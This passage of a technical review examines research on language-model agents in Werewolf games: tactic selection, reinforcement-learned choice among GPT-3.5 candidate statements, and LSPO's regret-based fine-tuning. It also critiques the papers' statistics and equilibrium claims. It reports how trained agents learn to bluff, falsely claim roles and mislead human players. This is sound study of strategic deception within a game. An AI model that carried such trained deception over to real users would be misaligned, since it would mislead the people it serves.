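| ReAct | 40% | 30% |
| Belief | 40% | 32% |
| Random tactic | 37% | 32% |
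| Tactic chosen by Gemini | 62% | 37% |
| Tactic chosen by trained policy | 70% | 50% |

Random tactics did no better than no tactics, so the gain comes from choosing the right tactic for the situation. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from training. The trained policy beat Gemini's own choices by 8 and 13 points, or about two and four games out of 30, and chance could easily produce gaps of that size. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 33-point lead over random tactics with Gemini players.

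The agent's 50 percent win rate does not show that it is as skilled as GPT-4, because some of the GPT-4 players were on its own side. *Learning to Discuss Strategically* nevertheless describes the result as a tie with GPT-4.

The researchers also counted votes against the tested agent, because a player who conceals its role well should attract fewer. With Gemini players, the trained agent averaged 1.10 votes per game, the same as when Gemini chose the tactic. With GPT-4 players, it averaged 1.87, compared with 1.73 for ReAct. Its higher win rate therefore did not come from attracting fewer votes.

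### Who deceives

The researchers counted how often GPT-4 chose each tactic in the 120 training games, according to the role a player started with.

| Starting role | All honest tactics | Deceptive evidence | Deceptive accusation | Deceptive defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 24.8% | 39.1% | 24.2% | 11.9% |
| Robber | 77.3% | 12.0% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Insomniac | 89.2% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
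| Villager | 97.7% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Seer | 98.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Troublemaker | 98.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

GPT-4 chose to deceive in three quarters of its turns as a werewolf and almost never as a Villager, Seer or Troublemaker. The Robber and the Insomniac fell in between. The researchers say this is because these two roles can look at their card again and may discover that they have become werewolves. The Robber's prompt also encourages it to conceal and deceive, so its figure does not show how often GPT-4 would deceive without encouragement.

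These are the habits of the untrained model. *Learning to Discuss Strategically* does not report how often the trained policy chose each tactic, so we cannot tell from its results whether training made any role more deceptive. It does give three examples of the trained agent deceiving others, which the paper calls bluffing, concealment and confrontation. The imitation term in training gives some reason to expect that the trained policy would choose each tactic about as often as GPT-4 does.

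The training data also contain too few lies by the village side for the policy to learn when lying helps. A Seer, for example, might gain by hiding its role until other players have committed to a story. But if all eight cards appeared equally often, the Seer had about 225 of the 1,800 turns and used a deceptive tactic in about four of them.

Because the list of tactics is fixed, researchers could easily test how much deception contributes to winning by removing the three deceptive tactics, retraining the policy and comparing the win rates for each role. The paper leaves the effect of different combinations of tactics to future work. Without such a comparison, the gain from choosing tactics well could come from better lies or from better timing of honest evidence and accusations.

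Even a complete count of tactics would measure deception imperfectly, because an honest tactic can mislead. In the example game, the Seer truthfully reports seeing a werewolf's card in player 4's hands, but the report turns the vote against a player who is now on the village side. The Seer does this by accident, but a werewolf can do it on purpose by mentioning only the true facts that make someone else look guilty. GPT-4's werewolves chose honest tactics in a quarter of their turns, and the labels do not show how many of those speeches served to mislead.

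The reverse can also happen. Player 4 believes it is still the werewolf. If it is instructed to accuse someone deceptively, it may accuse player 1, who is the werewolf by then. Although player 4 intends to deceive, the accusation is true and helps its new side.

Confusion adds to the problem, since an agent can say something false without meaning to. In a sample game in the paper, one player says in the first round that it acted as the Troublemaker, claims in the second to be the real Seer, and says in the third that it is sure its role is the Troublemaker. Some of this could be lying, but a model that had lost track of the game could make the same statements.

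The researchers call the handwritten list a major limitation because it depends on the features of a particular game. They suggest extracting tactics automatically from game records, and Xu and colleagues took a similar approach in 2025 by grouping utterances generated by a language model. As with the Thinker, the language model chooses the wording, so the policy cannot pick the more convincing of two deceptive accusations. In *The Stackelberg Speaker*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues optimize the utterances themselves for persuasive effect. They model each turn as a game in which the speaker moves first and tries to influence the next player's response.

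## Learning to choose among candidate utterances

Xu and colleagues presented their agent in October 2023 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. At every turn, GPT-3.5 proposes three actions that suit the situation, and a small trained network picks one. Training never changed GPT-3.5. Because the language model proposes actions during play, the agent doesn't rely on a list of moves or tactics written in advance, which would leave out whatever its designers didn't think of.

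### Deciding whom to believe

Before it acts, the agent breaks the game so far into single items, such as a death, a vote or a claim to be the Seer. It treats its own role, its night actions, the announcements and the votes as facts. It sorts other players' statements into potential truths and potential deceptions, depending on how reliable the speaker seems.

To rate each player's reliability, the language model guesses the player's role and gives a confidence from 5 (a random guess) to 10 (certain). Reliability equals the confidence if the guess is any role other than Werewolf, and 11 minus the confidence if the guess is Werewolf. A player whose role the model cannot determine gets a 6. Only statements from players rated above 6 count as potential truths.

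Suppose the model identifies player 2 as the Seer with confidence 8. Player 2's reliability is then 8, and the agent treats player 2's statements as potentially true. If the model identifies player 2 as a werewolf with the same confidence, the reliability is 3. Even a random guess of "werewolf" gives a reliability of only 6, which is too low. The agent therefore trusts only players it places on the village side with a confidence of at least 7.

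For each guess, the model also writes its reasoning and cites the items it used. Statements that no guess cites drop out of the record, so important information doesn't get lost among small talk. The new ratings then re-sort the remaining statements before the next guess. This loop can make an early mistake hard to undo. An agent that mistakes the real Seer for a werewolf classifies the Seer's reports as deceptions, then bases its next guess on that classification.

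### Three things a werewolf could say

The agent prompts the language model for several candidate actions because the model tends to give the same action repeatedly when prompted for only one. Xu and colleagues describe a game in which only a werewolf, the Seer and the Doctor remain, and all three know each other's roles. The werewolf can win only by killing someone that night, and the Doctor can protect one of the two possible victims. A werewolf who picks at random has an even chance of winning. GPT-3.5 chose to attack the Doctor in 9 of 10 trials. A Doctor who knew this would protect itself, and the werewolf would win only about one time in ten.

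For night actions and votes, the model lists three options in a single reply. For statements, it writes one per prompt, and each new one must differ strategically from those before it. To measure how much each extra proposal added, the researchers computed the distance between its embedding and that of the most similar earlier proposal. This distance was 0.35 for the second proposal and 0.37 for the third, but only 0.23 for the fourth and 0.16 for the fifth, so they chose three.

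In one of their examples, player 4 is a werewolf who thinks player 1 is probably the Seer. The model proposes three statements:

- Claim to be the Seer, report that player 1 is a werewolf, and call for a vote against player 1.
- Suggest that player 2 or player 3 might be a werewolf, and ask the group to examine their behaviour.
- Say that it would rather observe for now, and invite everyone to share their suspicions.

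The Atomic agent's 13 moves include claiming to be the Seer and targeting player 1, but its policy can't select both for the same speech.

Each proposal comes with private reasoning. The reasoning behind the offer to observe is that staying quiet may lead the others to suspect each other and make them easier to manipulate. The offer itself contains nothing false, so counting false claims would not reveal the intent to deceive.

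### How the network scores the candidates

The agent converts the sorted record and the role guesses into an embedding, and does the same for each candidate together with its reasoning. Another set of numbers describes the game state: the agent's seat and role, who is alive, past votes and deaths, and the guessed role of every player.

The network processes all of these inputs together through self-attention, a mechanism that adjusts each input in light of the others. It can therefore judge a candidate by the situation and by the alternatives. It then averages the inputs that describe the situation into one vector *s* and compares it with the vector *a*ᵢ for each candidate. In the standard form of attention, the probability of choosing candidate *i* is

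*P*(*i*) = exp(*s* · *a*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*s* · *a*ⱼ / √*d*),

where *d* is the number of entries in each vector and the sum runs over all three candidates. The dot product *s* · *a*ᵢ is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, and training adjusts the network so that this happens for candidates that lead to higher reward.

If the scaled dot products for player 4's three statements were 1, 0 and −1, the agent would falsely claim to be the Seer with probability 0.67, cast suspicion on players 2 and 3 with probability 0.24, and hold back with probability 0.09. It samples from these probabilities, so it can act differently when the same situation comes up again. The network's input doesn't include the order in which the model proposed the candidates, so it cannot learn to favor the first.

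### Rewards and training partners

Winning or losing dominates the reward. The step-wise rewards are small and mostly concern deaths and votes:

| Event | Werewolves | Village side |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolves win | +100 | −100 |
| Village wins | −100 | +100 |
| Werewolves kill a player at night | +5 | −5 |
| Seer finds a werewolf | −2 | +2 for the Seer |
| Doctor saves a player | −5 | +5 for the Doctor |
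| Vote removes a werewolf | −5 | +5 |
| Vote removes a village player | +5 | −5 |
| Village player votes for a werewolf | −1 | +1 for the voter |
| Village player votes for another village player | +1 | −1 for the voter |

The paper prints −5 for the village when the vote removes a werewolf, presumably a misprint for +5.

Players earn no reward for a statement itself, only for what it leads to. If player 4's false claim persuades three village players to vote for player 1, and player 1 leaves the game, the werewolves get 3 points for the votes and 5 for the elimination. By far the largest reward comes at the end of the game. The Thinker's werewolves, by contrast, could earn more by passing for the Seer than by winning. Rewards lose 5 percent of their value for each step of delay, so a win ten steps away is worth about 60 points at the time of the decision.

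The researchers first trained the policy by behaviour cloning on games between prompted agents. These agents guessed roles in the same way but proposed only one action. The researchers then trained the policy for 10 million steps with MAPPO, a version of proximal policy optimization for several agents. Unlike the Thinker's self-play, these games needed a language model at every turn, and the researchers ran many of them in parallel through several accounts with the model's provider.

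In each game, four randomly chosen players used the current policy and learned from the results. Each of the other three drew a policy from a population and used it for the whole game. The population started with six prompted agents, three werewolves with different styles and three village players. One village player hid its role, one revealed it after learning something important, and one had no special instructions. Saved versions of the trained policy joined the population over time. A werewolf using the current policy had a partner from the population half the time, so it could not rely on its partner sharing its habits.

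### What changed on the first night

After training, the werewolves chose their first victim almost uniformly, and the Doctor protected itself with probability 0.94, compared with 0.62 for the prompted agent. When two players claimed to be the Seer, villagers abstained much less often and voted more often for the false Seer.

The change in the Doctor's behaviour is close to optimal but has a small effect. If the werewolves choose at random, it raises the chance of saving a life on the first night from 17.5 to 19.6 percent.

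Random targeting gives the werewolves no immediate benefit against a Doctor who always protects itself. The Doctor is equally likely to be in any seat, so a werewolf who always attacks player 0 hits a protected player no more often than one who varies its targets. Always attacking player 0 hurts the werewolves only if the Doctor knows about it. Part of the improvement may come from a standard term in the training objective that slightly rewards spreading probability across actions, which matters most when the actions are equally good.

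Near-uniform targeting also depends on the language model. The policy can correct a preference among the three victims GPT-3.5 proposes, but there are five possible victims, and a player whom GPT-3.5 never proposed would be safe on the first night.

### How much the trained policy contributed

Xu and colleagues ran a tournament among five agents: Atomic, ReAct, ReCon, the 2023 agent that reflects on past games, and their own trained agent. Each agent played as the village against every agent, including itself, as the werewolves, with 100 games per pairing. The trained agent had the highest win rate on both sides against every opponent. This consistency is better evidence of its strength than its lead in any single matchup. Against villages played by the trained agent, the three prompted agents won 54 to 61 percent of their games as werewolves, and the trained agent won 70 percent.

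The tournament does not show which part of the agent was responsible, because the prompted agents also lacked its method of guessing roles. The researchers therefore removed parts of their agent one after another and had the reduced versions play against the full one.

| Version | Village | Werewolf | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Language model chooses among the candidates | 23% | 61% | 42% |
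| Language model proposes only one action | 22% | 61% | 41.5% |
| No role deduction either | 16% | 54% | 35% |

The full agent averages exactly 50 percent because its opponents are copies of itself. Replacing the trained policy with GPT-3.5's own choice lowers the average by 8 points, about half the total difference. If each figure comes from 100 games, as in the tournament, 8 points is about two and a half times the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation), so the policy probably helped.

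Proposing three candidates barely helped an agent when its language model chose among them, because the model still chose according to its usual preferences. In One Night Ultimate Werewolf, by contrast, Gemini's choice among six tactics clearly beat a random choice. Xu and colleagues' comparison does not include an agent that chooses at random among the three candidates, so the policy's advantage over GPT-3.5 could come partly from being less predictable and partly from recognizing better actions.

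Role deduction accounts for most of the remaining difference. In another test, the researchers gradually removed the evidence, the reasoning and the reliability ratings. With only the guessed roles left, the agent's win rates fell to 23 percent as the village and 62 percent as werewolves. Better notes on who is trustworthy therefore improved win rates about as much as the trained policy did, and they required only a prompt.

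Population training made less of a difference. An agent trained only by self-play won 26 percent of its games on the village side and 66 percent as werewolves, an average of 46 percent. That is 4 points below the full agent, a gap only slightly larger than one standard error. Training with varied partners and opponents may make an agent more robust, but chance could also explain the gap.

### Training the choice of statements

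In a separate test, the trained policy also chose the agent's statements, and the win rate rose from 66 to 70 percent for werewolves and from 28 to 30 percent for the village. Xu and colleagues attribute the larger gain for werewolves to the demands of the role, since villagers can be honest and concentrate on finding werewolves, while werewolves have to invent something convincing.

The explanation is plausible, but these figures don't support it. The researchers report an error of 3 points for each of the full agent's win rates but don't say how they calculated it. If these are standard errors and the comparison agent's are similar, the standard error of each gain is about 4 points, which is as large as the werewolves' gain and twice the village's. If we instead calculate it directly from the 100 games behind each win rate, it is more than 6 points.

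The two gains are also not independent, because the full agent's win rates of 30 and 70 percent come from the same games between copies of itself. Every additional village win is therefore a werewolf loss. If the village had won one more of 100 games, the figures would have been 31 and 69 percent, and both sides would have gained 3 points. Even a true 4-point gain for werewolves would have required about 2,000 games with each version to detect reliably.

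Villagers need to say something useful, even though choosing among candidate statements brought them only a small gain. Villages that said nothing won only about 5 percent of their games. The gain may have been small because GPT-3.5's three proposals were often similar enough in effect that choosing among them made little difference.

### Playing with people

Xu and colleagues recruited 160 people, who had to be adults and fluent in English. Twenty of them each played ten games with six copies of the trained agent. The other 140 formed 20 teams of seven, and each team played 30 games. A trained agent took one seat in ten of each team's games, a prompted agent took one seat in another ten, and all seven players were human in the remaining ten. The participants knew which player was the AI and that it might lie.

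The table shows the win rate of the player in the one seat that varied. Each figure comes from 100 games.

| Player in that seat | Village, with six agents | Werewolf, with six agents | Village, with six people | Werewolf, with six people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted agent | 25% | 61% | 29% | 54% |
| Trained agent | 30% | 70% | 36% | 67% |
| Human | 28% | 67% | 38% | 66% |

In games with people, the trained agent did about as well as a human and better than the prompted agent on both sides. Its average lead over the prompted agent was 10 points, about twice the standard error. This is fairly good evidence that the trained policy also works with human teammates and opponents, even though it trained without any human games.

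The evidence for human-level play is weaker. With 100 games per win rate, the study could miss a 10-point difference between the agent and the participants when playing either side. This uncertainty shows in the all-human games, where the village and werewolf win rates should add up to 100 percent but the two samples add up to 104. The researchers also recruited volunteers without selecting them for skill at Werewolf.

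In the results with six agents, a prompted agent that replaced one of the two trained werewolves won 61 percent of its games, and prompted agents of the same kind that replaced both also won 61 percent. Perhaps one weak partner is enough to cancel the benefit of training, for example by attracting suspicion to both werewolves. The samples are too small to distinguish this from a gradual decline with each replacement.

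One published game shows how a person could mislead the agent. The agent was the Doctor in seat 5, and the real Seer, player 1, had correctly identified player 0 as a werewolf. Player 4, the other werewolf, then claimed to be the Seer and vouched for the agent. The agent believed player 4 and urged the group to vote out the real Seer. Player 6 remarked that the agent was either on player 4's side or "just stupid". The agent then voted for player 6 instead of the Seer. The group voted out player 0 anyway, and the following night the agent protected player 4, the remaining werewolf.

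The real Seer settled the matter the next day with an argument from the rules. Four players were left. If player 0 had been innocent, two of the four would have been werewolves and the game would already have ended, so player 0 must have been a werewolf and player 1 the true Seer. The agent accepted this, voted against player 4 and won with the village. However, it had not found the proof itself, and being called innocent had been enough to win its trust.

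### Other language models and later tests

The policy reads embeddings of text, so it can choose among proposals from any language model. Xu and colleagues combined the policy they had trained on GPT-3.5's proposals with three other models and had each combination play 100 games against the original agent. Adding the policy raised the win rate from 23 to 35 percent for GPT-4, from 14 to 19 percent for LLaMA-7B and from 11 to 21 percent for ChatGLM-6B. Without the policy, GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 as the village, although it was the stronger model. When both used the policy, GPT-4 did better, perhaps because it supplied better candidates.

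The policy also transferred to games of slightly different sizes, raising the win rate from 18 to 23 percent with six players and from 27 to 30 percent with eight. These gains are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers expect that a larger change, such as a new win condition, would require retraining the policy but only minor edits to the prompts for role deduction and for proposing actions.

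Two later papers tested the agent again. In a 2025 follow-up, Xu and colleagues had it play against their newer agent. The older agent won 25 percent of its games as the village and 69 percent as werewolves, compared with 21 and 66 percent for an agent with 13 fixed moves. The two rank in the same order as in the original tournament, and the small gaps between them are again a problem. This time the paper reports errors of 8 and 12 points for the older agent's results, which also come from 100 games each.

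Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), a different group, ran the other test in *CaM-Wolf*, where several agents played 50 games on each side against ReAct. With GPT-4o as the language model, Xu and colleagues' agent won 34 percent of its games as the village and 86 percent as werewolves, an average of 60 percent. With Qwen2.5-72B, it won 30 and 84 percent, an average of 57. ReAct would average 50 percent against itself, so the agent's design still gave it an advantage with these newer models.

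However, ReCon, which uses only prompts, averaged 57 and 54 percent in the same tests, only 3 points lower with each model. Training's contribution to that lead is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues may have run this agent with its original policy, a new one or none, and they describe only a different agent in their comparison as training-based.

### Bluffs, sacrifices and slips

Xu and colleagues report several behaviours they call emergent, which skilled human players also show. In one game, their agent was a werewolf and the last to speak, and nobody had claimed to be the Seer. It claimed the role, said it had checked player 4 and found a werewolf, and asked the Doctor for protection. Player 4 was innocent. The bluff was effective because the real Seer had already spoken and could not contradict it before the vote.

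The agent also learned when to hold back. When it was the Seer and the only player it had checked had since died, it kept its role secret and encouraged the others to talk. When it was a werewolf and the group wanted to wait for more information, it abstained from voting because accusing someone might have drawn attention to it.

Werewolves sometimes voted against their own partner when most of the group already suspected that player. The step-wise penalty for losing a partner to the vote is 5 points, while the difference between winning and losing is 200. Ignoring the discount for later rewards, sacrificing a partner still increases the werewolves' expected reward if it raises their chance of winning by more than 2.5 percentage points. If the group was going to remove the partner anyway, joining the vote loses them even less.

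Cooperation on the village side is harder because the players have to identify their teammates first. In a sample game that the village won, the Doctor protected itself on the first night and survived the werewolves' attack. The Seer checked the Doctor that night and announced the next morning that this player was innocent. Both werewolves cast doubt on the Seer, but the group voted out one of the werewolves. On the second night, the remaining werewolf attacked the Seer, but the Doctor had chosen to protect the Seer. The Seer identified the werewolf that same night. The Doctor then explained why the attack supported the Seer's claim, and all five village players voted for the werewolf.

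In one game that the village lost, the last four players were the Doctor, the Seer, a villager and a werewolf. The Doctor voted for the werewolf, the werewolf and the villager voted for the Doctor, and the Seer abstained. If the Seer had voted for the werewolf, the vote would have been tied and the village would have had an even chance of winning immediately. Instead the Doctor was voted out, and the werewolf ended the game by killing the Seer that night. Training had made villagers less likely to abstain when two players claimed to be the Seer, but it had not eliminated harmful abstentions in general.

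GPT-3.5 must have proposed every bluff and sacrifice described as "emergent", because the policy can only choose among candidate utterances. Training could teach the agent when to use a false Seer claim, such as when it speaks last, but GPT-3.5 supplied the idea and the wording.

The agent's mistakes have the same source. Its werewolves occasionally revealed their role accidentally, because the model has to reason as a werewolf and then speak as a villager within a single reply. The researchers suggest separate requests for the reasoning and the statement. The agent also had trouble keeping its lies consistent. A werewolf might claim to be the Doctor on the first day, then say on the second that it had learned nothing during the night, as if it were an ordinary villager.

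Xu and colleagues say that both problems became less common because the policy could choose a better candidate. Unlike the Thinker, however, this agent has no filter that rejects a faulty speech. If all three candidates contain the same mistake, it still has to deliver one of them. Training the policy further would not help, because the language model would keep proposing the same kinds of speeches. In their 2025 paper, Xu and colleagues identify this reliance on a fixed model as the agent's remaining weakness.

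## Solving a simplified game made of utterance types

In 2025, Xu and colleagues replaced the fixed language model by training Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Their method, Latent Space Policy Optimization (LSPO), sorts everything a player might say into a few types of utterance. It estimates how good each type is by solving a simplified game, then fine-tunes the model to prefer the better types. The fine-tuned model produces new utterances, and the cycle repeats.

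### From speeches to latent strategies

Each iteration begins with 1,000 games among copies of the current model. At every speaking turn, the model proposes three strategically different statements. The program picks one at random as the player's speech, which keeps the recorded games varied. A two-day game has about ten speeches, so 1,000 games yield roughly 30,000 candidate statements.

The researchers then group each role's statements separately by their embeddings, using *k-means*, a standard clustering method. It places *k* centres among the statements, assigns each statement to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its statements, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Each group is a *latent strategy*, which counts as a single move in the simplified game.

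In the first iteration, the Werewolf role has three latent strategies, and the Seer, Doctor and Villager have two each. Each later iteration adds one strategy per role. Night actions and votes stay as they are, because players already choose them from short lists. If two werewolves and four village players are alive on the first day, their discussion can take 3² × 2⁴ = 144 forms in the first iteration and 5² × 4⁴ = 6,400 in the third, which a solver can handle.

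With two to five types per role, a latent strategy cannot record every important detail of an accusation, such as its target, which the Thinker's table always contained. K-means also groups statements by meaning, but statements with similar meanings may affect the game differently. "I checked player 3, who is a werewolf" and "I checked player 3, who is innocent" share most of their words, but the first accuses player 3 and the second defends them. If both land in the same cluster, the solver has to give them the same value.

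### Two rounds of regret by hand

The solver is counterfactual regret minimization, which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced for large games with hidden information. *Regret* measures how much more a player would have won by always taking a certain action instead of following its current strategy. After round *t*, the regret for action *a* is

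*R*ₜ(*a*) = *R*ₜ₋₁(*a*) + *u*(*a*, *σ*ₜ) − *u*(*σ*ₜ).

Here *u*(*σ*ₜ) is the player's expected payoff when everyone follows the strategies of round *t*, and *u*(*a*, *σ*ₜ) is the payoff if the player takes action *a* at this point and nothing else changes. In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to that action's regret, counting negative regrets as zero. If no regret is positive, the player chooses all actions with equal probability.

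Suppose a werewolf has three latent strategies. It can pose as a villager, claim to be the Seer, or reveal that it is a werewolf. This table uses invented chances of winning and gives regret in percentage points.

| | Pose as villager | Claim to be Seer | Reveal own role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in round 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of winning | 60% | 72% | 18% |
| Regret after round 1 | +10 | +22 | −32 |
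| Probability in round 2 | 31% | 69% | 0% |
| Chance of winning | 64% | 48% | 16% |
| Regret from round 2 alone | +11 | −5 | −37 |
| Total regret | +21 | +17 | −69 |
| Probability in round 3 | 55% | 45% | 0% |

In round 1, the werewolf chooses evenly among its options and wins 50 percent of its games on average. Claiming to be the Seer would have won 72 percent, so the regret for that claim is 22 points. In round 2, the werewolf therefore claims to be the Seer more than twice as often as it poses as a villager. The village players have also updated their strategies and become more suspicious of Seer claims, which now win only 48 percent of games. The werewolf's average is 53 percent, and posing as a villager has become the better choice. After adding the regrets from both rounds, the werewolf mixes the two almost evenly.

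The strategies can keep swinging back and forth like this. As *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) points out, the latest strategy does not settle at an equilibrium in most versions of the algorithm. The average over all rounds does settle at one in games where the guarantee applies. After two rounds, the werewolf's average is 32 percent posing, 51 percent claiming and 17 percent revealing. The 17 percent comes entirely from the even split between the three options in round 1, and it shrinks towards zero as long as the regret for revealing stays negative.

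A real game has many decision points, and the algorithm keeps separate regrets for each. It is called "counterfactual" because it weights each point's regrets by the probability that chance and the other players' moves would lead there if the player itself tried to reach it.

Even the simplified Werewolf game is too large for the algorithm to visit every decision point, so Xu and colleagues train a neural network for each role to predict regrets from a description of the situation, which includes the player's role, its night actions and the latent strategies used so far. The program estimates these regrets by playing through complete games, searching a few moves ahead from each point, and finishing every branch with all players following their previous strategies.

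### Turning regrets into preferences

Each speaking turn has three recorded candidate statements, each belonging to a latent strategy. The researchers next use the regrets of these strategies to rank the candidates and determine which one the model should prefer.

Two candidates of the same type have the same regret, so the ranking cannot separate them. In the first iteration, this happens at every turn of a Seer, Doctor or Villager, because there are three candidates but only two types, so at least two candidates share a type. The ranking also cannot place a convincing false Seer claim above a clumsy one in the same cluster.

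The fine-tuning method is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers. For a preferred statement *y*⁺ and a rejected statement *y*⁻, it minimizes

*L* = −log *S*(*β* · *m*), where *m* = log [*π*(*y*⁺) / *π*₀(*y*⁺)] − log [*π*(*y*⁻) / *π*₀(*y*⁻)].

*π* is the probability the model now gives a statement, *π*₀ is the probability before training, and *S*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ). At the start, *m* is zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training makes the preferred statement ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, *m* rises to 4.6 and, with the researchers' setting of *β* = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.49. This takes only small changes per token, since making each token in a 60-token statement 4 percent more likely makes the whole statement about ten times as likely.

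Xu and colleagues write that a statement with lower regret is preferred. This would be backwards under their own formula, in which high regret marks an action the player should have taken more often. In the example above, a model trained to prefer low regret would learn to reveal that it is a werewolf. The appendix uses the same definition of regret as the main text, and players there choose actions in proportion to positive regret, so high regret is good there too. The appendix does not explain the contradiction.

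The most likely explanation is a mix-up between two meanings of "regret". *Preference-CFR* (2024) defines regret in this algorithm as what a player feels for *not* choosing an action. In everyday speech, people regret what they did, and less regret is better. Reversing the sign of every regret in the table turns one meaning into the other and gives posing as a villager the lowest value. The results also suggest that the training went in the right direction, because the models stopped revealing their role and won more games. Reversed preferences should have made them reveal their role more often and win fewer games.

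Even with the right sign, a preference pair records only which statement ranks higher, not the solver's mix of, for example, 55 percent posing and 45 percent claiming. Posing has the higher regret, 21 compared with 17, so it is preferred in every comparison with claiming in that situation. DPO's loss keeps falling as *m* grows, and the labels don't include the 55 percent target at which the model should stop. Xu and colleagues use a low learning rate and only two passes over the data, which limits how far the model moves. Still, fine-tuning could replace the model's old predictable habit with a new one, and removing such habits was a main reason for solving the game.

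### Why two teams are not two players

Xu and colleagues describe the solver's strategies as near-optimal in the simplified game. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a proof would support that description. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) gives the standard bound on the distance from a Nash equilibrium. This bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds halves it.

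Werewolf has seven players, and in games with more than two, the algorithm leads only to a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, no player would have done better over the whole history of play by sticking to one fixed strategy while the others played as they did. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) distinguishes this from a Nash equilibrium, which is a stronger condition.

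A team can coordinate poorly and still be in a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the village wins 40 percent of its games if the Seer reports its findings and the villagers trust such reports, and 25 percent if the Seer stays silent and the villagers ignore all claims. It wins only 10 percent if the Seer reports but is ignored, or if the Seer stays silent and the villagers trust claims, which are then all false. Silence and distrust are therefore an equilibrium, because neither the Seer nor the villagers can gain by changing alone, even though the village would win 40 percent if they changed together. *Hidden-Role Games* rejects Nash equilibrium as the standard for games like Werewolf because it does not account for this kind of coordination.

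One apparent remedy is to treat each team as a single player. This is nearly accurate for the werewolves, who know each other and learn almost everything together, but the village's members know different things. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* that a team whose members hold different information is equivalent to one player who forgets. A single village player would know the result of the night's check when acting as the Seer, then have to choose without that knowledge when acting as a villager a moment later.

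The convergence proof requires players who never forget. If a player can forget, small regrets at every decision point no longer guarantee a small regret for the whole game. *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (2016) constructs a game in which the algorithm can settle on a strategy whose payoff is arbitrarily far below what the player could have guaranteed.

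Researchers on *adversarial team games*, in which two teams have opposite interests, have found a way to restore the guarantee. *A Marriage between Adversarial Team Games and 2-player Games* (2022) replaces a team with a coordinator who knows only what all its members know. The coordinator tells each member in advance what to do in every possible private situation. This turns the game into an ordinary two-player game, but a much larger one. A Seer who has checked one of six other players, with two possible results, is in one of 12 situations. If there are two latent strategies to choose from in each situation, the coordinator has 2¹² = 4,096 possible instructions for a single speech, and if there are four, it has almost 17 million.

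Carminati and colleagues make the converted game more compact and can solve it quickly when teammates' private information differs little. In general, though, finding an equilibrium between two such teams is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the games grow.

Hidden roles make the game even harder to solve, because the villagers cannot agree on a secret plan before they know who is on their side. *Hidden-Role Games* shows that the order in which the two sides commit to their strategies makes a large difference here, unlike in an ordinary two-player zero-sum game. If the werewolves had to commit first, the village could choose a password that they do not know, and everyone who failed to say it on the first day would be a werewolf. A sensible solution therefore has the village commit first, against werewolves who know its strategy and can imitate it. When all discussion is public, as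 in Werewolf, finding this solution is NP-hard in general.

LSPO's rewards are also not quite zero-sum. Each winner gets 300 points and each loser loses 300, but every surviving player also gets 5 points per round. Both teams can therefore earn a little more by making the game last longer.

The solver may still have found good strategies. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) used the same algorithm to build champion programs for multiplayer poker, and DeepRole used it to beat people at Avalon. Xu's earlier *Fictitious Cross-Play* (2023) looked for a "global" Nash equilibrium in games that mix cooperation and competition. LSPO does not include such a method, so the evidence for its strategies is the games it won.

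### Adding moves to the list

The solver can only use the types of utterance it already has, so each iteration ends by generating new ones. Xu and colleagues begin their experiments with a simpler case of this problem, rock-paper-scissors with Spock and Lizard added. This game is small enough that they can calculate exactly how exploitable a player is when it lacks some of the moves.

Suppose a player who knows only the three original moves discovers Spock and solves the four-move game. Spock does at least as well as rock against all four moves, so the solution drops rock and mixes evenly among paper, scissors and Spock. But Lizard beats paper and Spock and loses only to scissors, so an opponent who always plays Lizard wins a third of a stake per round on average, as much as Spock won against the three original moves. Discovering Lizard first would not help, because Lizard loses to both rock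 and scissors. The solution would still be an even mix of the three original moves, and Spock would still beat it on average. The player can become unexploitable only by knowing all five moves and choosing evenly among them.

Expanding the list can therefore leave an agent just as vulnerable to attacks from outside it, even if the agent has solved each version perfectly. In Werewolf, nobody has the complete list. Xu and colleagues argue that the process must end in theory, because a limited vocabulary and a maximum length allow only a finite number of statements. That number is too large for the limit to matter in practice, since Llama-3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows roughly 10²⁵⁵ different sequences of 50 tokens.

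Win rates levelled off after about five iterations. The model may have covered the useful strategies, or a model of this size may not be able to invent or express any more.

### Results over three iterations

Xu and colleagues had each iteration's agent play 100 games on each side against the third iteration's agent. They also asked the agents to guess the other players' roles before every vote.

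| Iteration | Wins as werewolves | Wins as the village | Roles guessed correctly as werewolves | Roles guessed correctly as the village |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 18% | 74% | 60% |
| 2 | 63% | 23% | 79% | 67% |
| 3 | 73% | 27% | 83% | 73% |

After two more iterations, the agent won 76 percent of games as the werewolves and 30 percent as the village. The figures for the first three iterations did not change in this longer test, so the opponent was presumably still the third iteration's agent. If so, the fifth agent averaged 53 percent against it, compared with 50 percent for the third agent against itself. Nearly all of the improvement came from the second and third iterations.

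The werewolves became better at finding the players with special powers. From the first iteration to the third, their success rate rose from 61 to 73 percent for the Seer and from 49 to 67 percent for the Doctor. The village's success rate at identifying werewolves rose from 59 to 72 percent.

DPO trained only the model's statements, and no reward depended on guessing roles. The werewolves' progress suggests that the model also became better at reading other players, since the village agents they faced stayed the same. Village players also became better at recognizing each other. For example, they identified ordinary villagers 67 percent of the time at first and 82 percent later. But their teammates came from the same iteration, so part of this gain may come from clearer speeches instead of better listening.

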